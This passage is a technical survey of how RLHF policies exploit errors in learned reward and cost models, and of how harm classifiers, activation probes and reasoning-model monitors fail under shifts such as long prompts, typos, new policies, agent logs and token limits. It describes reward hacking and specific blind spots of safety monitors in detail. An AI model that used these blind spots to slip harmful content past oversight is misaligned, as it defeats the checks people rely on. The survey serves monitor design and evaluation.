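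The result depends on how much reward the missed harmful replies receive. If reward were unrelated to harm, the harmful share would stay at 0.1% for every n. If each missed reply scored higher than 99% of the harmless replies but lower than the top 1% of them, the share would rise to about 3.7% at n = 100, then fall to almost zero at n = 1,000, because the sample would nearly always include a harmless reply with a higher reward. Strong selection is therefore most dangerous when breaking the constraint earns more reward than any permitted behaviour can. Constraints often exist because breaking them is beneficial in this way, since an action with no benefit would not need to be forbidden.

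### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with a better policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a reward model with a small average error can still lead to high regret. They fix a prompt and a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and measure the reward model's mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's replies. For any algorithm that selects replies using these scores, there is a true reward and a reward model with this error for which

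regret ≥ ¼ √(C · ε²)

C measures how poorly the reference policy covers the replies of the better policy. It is the average density ratio between the two policies over the better policy's replies, which equals the mean squared importance weight. The theorem requires C to be at least 16 and no higher than the reference policy allows. If the typical error is 0.01 and C is 2,500, the regret can be at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than ten times the error.

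This is a worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. The worst case applies even to a cautious algorithm that stays with the reference policy, because that algorithm misses the better replies. Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on school maths problems. As n grew, the learned reward of the chosen answers kept rising, while their accuracy first improved and then declined.

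The theorem is about lost reward, but the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the constraint gap gives a similar result for costs. In the best-of-n example, the mean squared error over the accepted replies is 10/9,510. A policy that produced only the ten missed replies would have a mean squared weight of 951. Their product is 1, so the bound allows a gap of 1. This policy reaches that gap because all its replies are harmful and the learned cost counts none of them as harmful. Low average error on the reference policy's replies therefore limits harm only for policies that stay near that policy.

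### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Most training methods for chat models subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a learned constraint, the objective becomes

E[r − λĉ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − λĉ)/β)

If a missed harmful reply and a harmless reply have the same learned cost, λ cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose every harmless reply has the same reward and every missed harmful reply has a reward 1 higher. The odds of missed harm are then the reference odds, 10 to 9,500, multiplied by exp(1/β). Missed harm makes up 0.8% of replies at β = 0.5, 13.5% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Raising λ does not change these figures, so only the penalty limits missed harm.

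A limit on KL divergence constrains rare behaviour only weakly, because KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-n sampling from many replies with distinct rewards, KL is about log n − (n − 1)/n nats, using natural logarithms. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 raises it only from 3.6 to 5.9 nats, while harm in the example rises from 10% to 65%. The chi-squared divergence, which is the mean squared density ratio minus 1, rises from about 49 to 499.

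Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes while cars drive as people usually do, but the correlation breaks down when a policy optimises speed alone. The paper recommends a chi-squared penalty to reduce reward hacking.

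Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the states and actions a policy visits, not just in its choice of action in each state. This matters for robots because a small change in steering can take a robot somewhere very different. The researchers tested the penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model. In all four, it led to higher true reward than penalising only changes in action choices.

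*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy. If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and their correlation there is ρ, a slightly looser version is

true improvement ≥ ρ · (learned improvement) − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

If the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the learned reward improves by 3 standard deviations, the policy is guaranteed to have a higher true reward than the reference as long as χ² is below about 38. Above that, the true reward may have fallen.

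For a cost, the same reasoning limits how much the true cost can increase. If the average learned cost does not change, the true cost can still rise by up to √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² standard deviations. A high correlation between learned and true cost is not enough to prevent this; the correlation is 0.99 over the 10,000 candidates in the best-of-n example. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

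A strong KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The paper's method instead steers training away from sharp peaks in the objective, where, under some assumptions, the reward model is less accurate. A confident error that covers a broad region would not form such a peak, so this method could leave it in place.

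### Measurements on reward models

To measure how far training can go before a reward model fails, researchers need a true score for every reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller reward model, and the policy is then trained on the smaller model's scores. The experiments compared the two models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. Larger policies performed better overall, but the gap between their learned and gold scores was similar to that of smaller policies.

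Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used the same design to test whether retraining solves the problem. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons on the latest policy's replies, retrained the reward model and trained a policy. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, but a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every method.

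Policies did best when each round restarted from the original model. When a policy over-optimised in one round and training continued from it, a better reward model often could not repair it. Wolf and colleagues studied reward models that score general quality, so their threshold of 200 nats should not be treated as a safe limit for a cost model. In the best-of-n example, missed harm had already reached 65% at 5.9 nats.

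An earlier experiment tested response shift, where the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the replies. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities can then serve as reward scores. The researchers trained both kinds on one set of replies and tested them on replies that Llama 3 8B wrote before and after preference training. The implicit model was consistently less accurate.

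Their wider tests changed the prompts, replies and sources of labels together. Ordinary reward models lost between 3 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and implicit ones did about 3 points worse on average. Some of the loss may come from disagreement between the people or models that labelled each dataset. The difference between the two kinds did not appear on familiar data, where each was more accurate in about half of the comparisons.

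### Safe RLHF's three rounds

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round of Safe RLHF. They measured how often it correctly classified replies as harmful or harmless, and how often it identified the more harmful of two replies.

| Cost model accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| More harmful of two | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

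Classification accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round, but researchers trained a new cost model each round and used new training and test data, so the drop doesn't measure how much a fixed model degrades. The replies came from the latest policy, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful replies in attacks on the model. Later test sets may have been harder, with fewer obvious cases. Measuring degradation would require testing the first cost model, unchanged, on replies from the later policies.

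Meanwhile, human-judged harm fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, so a policy can improve greatly even as the cost model's accuracy drops. The test prompts included a tenth of the attack prompts from each phase, so the improvement was not limited to easy cases. But the result comes from repeated labelling and retraining, so it does not show that the first cost model could have supported all three rounds.

These cost models also overestimated the cost of some harmless replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the ranking loss forces the model to give one of two harmless replies a higher cost. It also shows replies that received high costs because they contained certain terms, regardless of context. Training against such a model can teach a policy to avoid those terms, which lowers the learned cost whether or not the content becomes safer.

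### Updating the cost model during training

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a learned constraint can remain reliable while a policy is optimised against it. They first train their cost model on runs collected in advance. During policy training, they regularly label a small batch of the current policy's runs, retrain the cost model, and compare the share of runs it scores as unsafe with the share labelled unsafe. If the model's share is too low, they increase the margin that separates unsafe runs from the threshold.

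The Button task was one of six simulated robot tasks. The table gives the true cost at the end of training for the other five, with an ordinary ranking-based cost model for comparison.

| Task | Limit | Policy trained on true cost | Updated cost model | Ranking-based cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 |
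| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |

With the updated cost model, the average true cost was within the limit on every task, including Button. Policies trained on the true cost slightly exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks in the table, so some small violations are due to optimisation noise.

The updated and ranking-based models also differ in their loss functions, so this table does not isolate the effect of labels from the current policy. A more direct comparison used the same loss with and without those labels. On Push, the true cost was 37.48 without them and 34.86 with them, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to be convincing. The earlier result on Goal, 22.70 compared with 18.50, is clearer.

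Li and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires the cost model to learn faster than the policy, so that it can keep up with the policy's changing behaviour. The policy is locally optimal under the learned constraint, but the theorem does not bound how far that constraint is from the true one. In the experiments, error-free labels from the simulator linked the learned constraint to the true one. Human labels would be noisier. Matching the share of unsafe runs can also hide mistakes, since ten missed violations and ten false alarms cancel out.

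### High-confidence guarantees

A policy can pass its cost limit on a small test set by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts, trains a policy under a stricter limit than necessary, and then calculates an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost over the held-out prompts:

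upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test replies, and t depends on the permitted chance of failure, δ. If 1,000 replies have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, the bound at δ = 0.1 is about −0.6. This is below a limit of zero, so the policy passes. If the bound were above the limit, the algorithm would return no policy.

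Under the theorem, the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ, but "unsafe" here means that the average learned cost is above the limit. The guarantee therefore covers sampling error in the test but not the constraint gap. A policy that produced only the ten missed replies from the best-of-n example would pass, and a larger test sample would only tighten the bound on the average learned cost, which is the wrong quantity.

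The meaning of the cost limit is uncertain because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the term that sets the threshold in Safe RLHF. Nothing in the loss therefore makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as in training, and warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

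In 30 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that failed on a large held-out set. The trials used the cost model to define failure, so this result confirms the test's statistics but doesn't show whether the model missed any harm. Even the statistical evidence is only just sufficient, because zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, close to the permitted 10%.

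GPT-4 also compared replies from the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF policies to 100 unseen prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF reply less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. This suggests a real improvement, but the theorem does not cover it. HC-RLHF's safety test could use human harm labels instead of learned costs. Its guarantee would then apply to harm as those people judge it, for prompts like those in the test.

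### Controlling the tail of the learned cost

An average can hide a few very costly replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy and of the reference policy and compares them at each quantile, so that median is compared with median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. It then requires the total reduction in cost to reach a chosen amount:

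∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w(q) is the weight given to that quantile. If all the weight is on the highest quantiles, only the replies with the highest costs count.

With equal weights, this constraint can still allow the tail to get worse, because it counts increases in cost as zero. Suppose every reference reply has a cost of 0, and the new policy's replies have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and +50 in the rest. The total reduction is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies κ = 10, although the cost of the worst tenth of replies has risen by 50. The paper's guarantee that risk falls by κ requires such increases to vanish, which, according to the paper, typically happens near the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would rule out this example.

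All of these costs come from the cost model, so RAD controls the tail of the learned cost. If the model gives a harmful reply a low cost, that reply does not appear in the tail, however severe the harm is.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues evaluated seven versions of RAD, first with the cost model used in training and then with GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. The two evaluations sometimes disagreed. The cost model rated 96% of replies from a version with "Wang" weights as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the judge preferred the two about equally often (24.7% and 25.5%, with the rest ties). The cost model rated only 88% of replies from a version that targets a single quantile as safe, but the judge preferred that version to Safe RLHF by 39.6% to 31.8%.

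Five of the seven versions, mostly those that gave more weight to the tail, won more comparisons than they lost against Safe RLHF. Controlling the learned tail may therefore reduce harm in practice. The evidence is weak, because each version had only three training runs and some results varied by more than 10 points between runs. The prompts also differed between the two evaluations, so the cost model's errors may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

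## How harm classifiers perform on unfamiliar inputs and models

Unfamiliar cases also come from sources other than policy training. Users paste whole code repositories into a chat, platforms write new rules, and engineers replace the model whose activations a classifier reads. Researchers have tested harm classifiers under many of these changes. Some classifiers lost a few points of accuracy, while others missed almost all harmful cases and raised no more false alarms than before.

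WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, was an early benchmark for such tests. Its toxicity task trains a classifier on online comments and scores it separately for each demographic group that the comments mention. These scores can reveal a failure on one group that average accuracy hides. However, the comments all have the same format, while later studies changed more than the topic.

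### Translated prompts and translated replies

A reward model or cost model scores a reply together with its prompt, and either one can be unfamiliar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the two separately. Their reward model scored two summaries of a text, and they measured how often it gave the higher score to the summary people preferred. They then machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

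| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Prompts (texts) | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| Replies (summaries) | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. Translating the replies removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, which would be 50% accurate, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself, because people had compared the summaries in English and a machine translation may blur the differences they noticed.

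In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words. When they changed a small share of the words in the replies, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. For this model, slightly unfamiliar replies, which policy training can produce, were therefore more likely to cause a silent failure than gibberish.

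### Longer prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a change that leaves the harmful request the same. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Because the model computes these activations anyway, a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model on every prompt.

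The training data contained short attacks, conversations that escalate into attacks, and harmless requests, some of which resembled attacks. Most of the probes were trained without long prompts. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Lengthening the prompts this way is covariate shift, because adding code to a harmful request does not make it harmless.

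Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, which also contained only short prompts. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
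| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked to classify | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +10, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens sit in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

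An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant:

score = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, with a_j = exp(q · y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j, v_j is that token's score, and q is a learned vector. The full probe adds up several such terms. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a code token, the harmful tokens carry 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 2% in the long one. The probe then gives the long prompt a score of about −0.8 and accepts the attack.

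This failure would be hard to notice in deployment. If 1% of long prompts were attacks, the attention probe would flag about 0.12% of all long prompts. That is below its 0.3% false alarm rate on short harmless prompts, so the label-shift formula would give a negative prevalence of attacks, which an operator might round to zero. The failure is also hard to see in the study's overall error measure, which combines nine test sets and weights false alarms heavily. The attention probe scored 3.53% on that measure.

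Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens instead of an average keeps harmless text from diluting the signal from harmful text, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token had a one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time at 1,000 tokens and about 9% of the time at 900,000 tokens. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

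The windowed probe computes the attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging weakens the effect of a single misleading token more than that of a harmful request, which fills several windows. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, although its training data contained none. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens, and the final one missed 4.76% of long attacks.

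The ordinary attention probe did slightly better when trained on long prompts, missing 1.34%. This raised the training cost by a factor of 22, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. It also requires developers to know in advance which shift to prepare for. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, but this helped much less than improving the design. Validation data without long prompts is a poor guide to which version will handle them.

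Both repairs raised the false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts from zero to about 1.2%. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, less than 1% of the windowed probe's flags would be correct.

A cascade can reduce this problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model. It uses two thresholds on the probe's score:

- at or below the lower threshold, accept the prompt
- between the two, ask the language model
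- at or above the upper threshold, flag the prompt

When the windowed probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though they warn that the error bars are wide. The cascade depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. In the example above, the linear probe gives the long attack almost the same score as pure code, so a cascade using it would accept the attack without consulting the language model.

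The language models received a written instruction instead of training on labelled prompts. Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. But the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so replacing a probe with a language model does not guarantee that long attacks will be caught.

The windowed probe also missed 26% of attacks that started harmlessly and escalated over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

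### New categories of harm

A new platform may define harm differently, whereas a longer prompt leaves the definition unchanged. Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, prohibits 25 categories of content. These include threats and hate speech, which appear in most safety policies, as well as asking for donations and directing users to other platforms, which do not.

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, built a test of 2,872 prompts and replies, which policy experts labelled under Roblox's rules. They compared several guard models (language models trained to classify harm) on this test and on public ones such as BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. In the notation used earlier,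 with prevalence p, missed-harm rate m and false alarm rate f,

F1 = 2p(1 − m) / (2p(1 − m) + pm + (1 − p)f)

| Model | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 3.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 15.1 |
| NemoGuard | 77.6 | 23.6 |
| BingoGuard | 86.4 | 25.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o (a general model) | 83.8 | 66.3 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3 | 79.6 |
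| Roblox Guard 1.0 without synthetic data | 85.3 | 20.3 |

About 31% of Roblox's test cases are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 47.4. Four of the five outside guard models scored lower. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5, which, with that share of harmful cases, means it missed at least 94% of the violations, however many false alarms it raised.

Much of this is concept shift. A message asking for donations is harmless under most policies but violates Roblox's, so a guard model that accepts it may be applying its own training policy correctly. Improving general accuracy would not fix that. BeaverTails results don't predict the problem either, since BingoGuard had the second-highest score there but reached only 25.9 on Roblox's test.

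Nandwana and colleagues present Roblox Guard as a model that adapts to unfamiliar policies. Much of its training data was synthetic, and the language model that wrote the prompts for that data had been given Roblox's policy document, so Roblox Guard's score of 79.6 on Roblox's test does not measure transfer to an unfamiliar policy. Without the synthetic data, the same model scored 20.3 on that test while losing only two points on BeaverTails. The 20.3 is the better estimate of how well training on public data transfers to Roblox's rules. GPT-4o, a general model, transferred much better, scoring 66.3, though it was still well behind the model trained for the task.

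### New sources under one policy

A classifier may fail on a new dataset because the dataset was labelled under a different policy, or for other reasons. To rule out policy differences, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GuardZoo in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They collected 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets and relabelled them all under one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every example, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed.

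Mo and colleagues then trained guard models on seven of the nine sources and tested them on new examples from those seven and on the two held-out sources. For every fine-tuned guard model tested on the held-out sources, F1 fell by at least 24 points, while accuracy fell by only 3 to 8 points.

Some of the fall in F1 is due to label shift. Together, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that about 58–63% of the familiar test cases were harmful, compared with 15–24% of the held-out ones. F1 falls when harmful cases become rarer, even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. The third column below estimates this effect, assuming that 60% of the familiar cases and 20% of the held-out ones were harmful.

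| Fine-tuned guard model | F1, familiar sources | F1 expected from the change in prevalence alone | F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 69 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 68 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 69 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 68 | 36.9 |

Other prevalences within those ranges give expected scores between about 59 and 77. The change in prevalence alone can therefore explain the whole fall for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and their ability to recognise harm may have transferred well. The two Qwen3Guard models did much worse than prevalence can explain. The larger one missed less than 9% of harmful cases from familiar sources but between 65% and 77% from held-out sources.

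All four models had the same training data and almost the same scores on familiar sources, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict which model would fail. Accuracy on the held-out sources was little help either, since Qwen3Guard 8B was still right 81% of the time because most of the cases were harmless and it accepted nearly all of them.

Mo and colleagues also built RouteGuard, in which one model selects which of five specialised classifiers examines a message. On the held-out sources, its larger version identified the type of harm better than any single model. It was hardly better at separating harmful from harmless messages, with an F1 of 66.3 compared with 66.1 for Llama Guard.

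### Typing errors

Unfamiliar wording can affect a harm classifier even when the source and topic stay the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Like many such probes, it read only the activation at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three small errors to each test message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. In a separate check, the errors preserved the meaning in about 95% of cases.

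At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of harmful inputs missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. AUC covers all possible thresholds, most of which nobody would use, so it can stay close to 1 while detection at the chosen threshold falls.

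David and colleagues found that typos affected the probe most when they were near the end of a message, close to where the probe reads. A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43–56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after each message, so that the probe read a few tokens later, reduced the loss in detection from 12 points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

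Using more of the message helped with some errors but not others. A small neural network that averaged over all tokens lost only 0.3 points when the errors were near the end. It lost 16.8 points when every second word had a typo, compared with 6.9 for the original probe. Each design was most vulnerable to a different kind of noise, so robustness to one kind is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

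These losses are small compared with the effect of testing on data from a new source. David and colleagues trained probes of five designs on 29 public datasets. With random splits of those datasets, AUC was 0.998 and accuracy was above 99%. When they left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 and accuracy to between 77% and 81%, before they added any typos.

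### From chat to agent traces

Language models increasingly act as agents that call tools, read files and send messages over many steps. A harmful action may appear as one line in a long log instead of as an answer to a harmful question. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models for chat could recognise harm in this format.

Qwen3Guard 0.6B had F1 scores between 66 and 86 on eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, but only 9.8 on ATBench, a benchmark of agent logs. Two larger classifiers scored even lower, with 8.3 for Qwen3Guard 4B and 7.3 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The 0.6B model's calibration error also rose, from at most 9.3 points on chat to 49.2 on agent logs, so its confidence would not be a reliable way to choose which agent logs to send to human reviewers.

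Some models did transfer to the agent logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are general models rather than specialised guards, scored 61.9 and 66.5, and DynaGuard, a guard model that takes a user-written policy as input, scored 60.5. PolicyGuard, which specialises in policy violations, scored 87.6 on its own benchmark but only 7.1 on ATBench, so a specialised guard can be as limited as a chat guard when the format changes.

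Pham and colleagues trained a guard model to handle several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets, had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent log and a multi-agent log, and retrained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on all versions. One term in the training objective makes the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. Another penalises confidence that exceeds the model's reliability across the versions, and penalises underconfidence less.

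The retrained model scored 66.4 on ATBench, and its F1 on chat fell by an average of only 0.35 points. Training on the rewritten cases without the two extra terms gave a score of 46.7, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the data. The term that aligns representations accounted for nearly all of the rest. The term for confidence had little effect on F1, but without it the calibration error was 26.4 points instead of 7.9.

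The new model's training data included agent logs, though these were synthetic and formatted differently from ATBench's. Its result therefore measures transfer between two kinds of agent log, which is easier than transfer from chat to agent logs. Pham and colleagues warn that synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones, and do not claim that the model will handle new tools or new types of harm.

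### A new model under an old classifier

A classifier that reads another model's activations or embeddings can fail when developers update that model, even if users' messages stay the same. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The updated model computes different numbers for the same text. Ordinary training doesn't keep the meaning of each number fixed, so an old classifier may apply its rule to numbers that now mean something else.

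Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a linear toxicity classifier on small Qwen models' embeddings of online comments. They then simulated such an update by adding random noise to the test embeddings while leaving the classifier unchanged. AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. According to the paper, 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. Its other figures imply a share of about 80%, since 38.4% of all test cases were confident errors and 48.3% were errors of any kind.

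Confidence stayed high because random noise moves the classifier's linear score up or down but does not pull it towards zero, where confidence is lowest. An operator who watched only average confidence would have seen a modest decline while the classifier performed no better than chance.

The noise was much larger than the paper suggests, however. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°. Their formula adds independent noise of this size to each of an embedding's 896 coordinates, and the embedding itself has length 1. The length of the added noise is then

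0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

A typical coordinate of the embedding is only about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate is about 60% as large. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. A 1° rotation would need noise of about 0.0006 per coordinate.

David and colleagues found an average angle of 34.6° between the activations of entirely different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a rotation of 31° could remove much of what distinguishes one text from another. Sahoo and colleagues also report that noise below 0.01 reduced AUC by less than 5%. By the same calculation, noise of 0.01 is a rotation of about 17°, so the classifier tolerated far more than 1°.

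Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the method they describe. In one version, they add the same fixed vector to every embedding, and AUC again falls to about chance at the largest setting. Adding that vector should change every score of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount. This can push many scores across the threshold and ruin accuracy, but it should barely change their ranking, and therefore AUC.

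Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates and did not test a real one. They acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their simulation, and list the size of real changes as an open question. Their experiment shows that a broken embedding classifier can remain confident, but not how often updates break one. Their advice to retrain and retest the classifier with every update is still sensible, because testing is a small burden compared with an unnoticed failure. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxicity harder to detect, but they compared a 0.6B base model with a 4B tuned one, so the difference in size could explain the result.

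### Monitors that run out of tokens

Some operators ask a language model to rate the risk of each message. A reasoning model generates hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and both count towards the limit on output length. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested what happens when that limit is too low.

Three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each asked to rate 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the 100 prompts, and these scores separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score for any prompt. Their hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so they returned an empty string with no error message.

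The effect of an empty answer depends on the software that reads it. Leong's program recorded an empty answer as 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, in an earlier test with the same limit, 12 of 31 models had appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, which Leong had first attributed to their training. The error was noticeable because it produced false alarms on harmless prompts. A program that recorded empty answers as safe would pass every harmful prompt, and that error would be much harder to notice because most traffic is harmless and a score of zero looks normal.

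A limit between these extremes can be more deceptive than a very low one. Leong measured how often o3 returned a valid score at different limits and fitted a curve to the results:

P(valid score) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T is the token limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the answers are valid, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with a machine-generated suffix. At a limit of 80 tokens, the curve for harmless prompts predicts that more than 99% of them will get a valid score, but only 13% of the harmful prompts got one. A developer who tried the monitor on harmless messages would find that it worked. If the program treated empty answers as safe, the monitor would miss at least 87% of those harmful prompts.

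The harmful prompts were also longer and had unusual endings, so it is unclear whether o3 reasoned longer because they were harmful. The curves come from one model and one instruction. Leong estimates that o3 needs about 164 tokens to return a valid score for 90% of the harmful prompts, and advises operators to count every empty answer as a monitor failure instead of giving it a default score.

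## Detecting a failing cost model without labels

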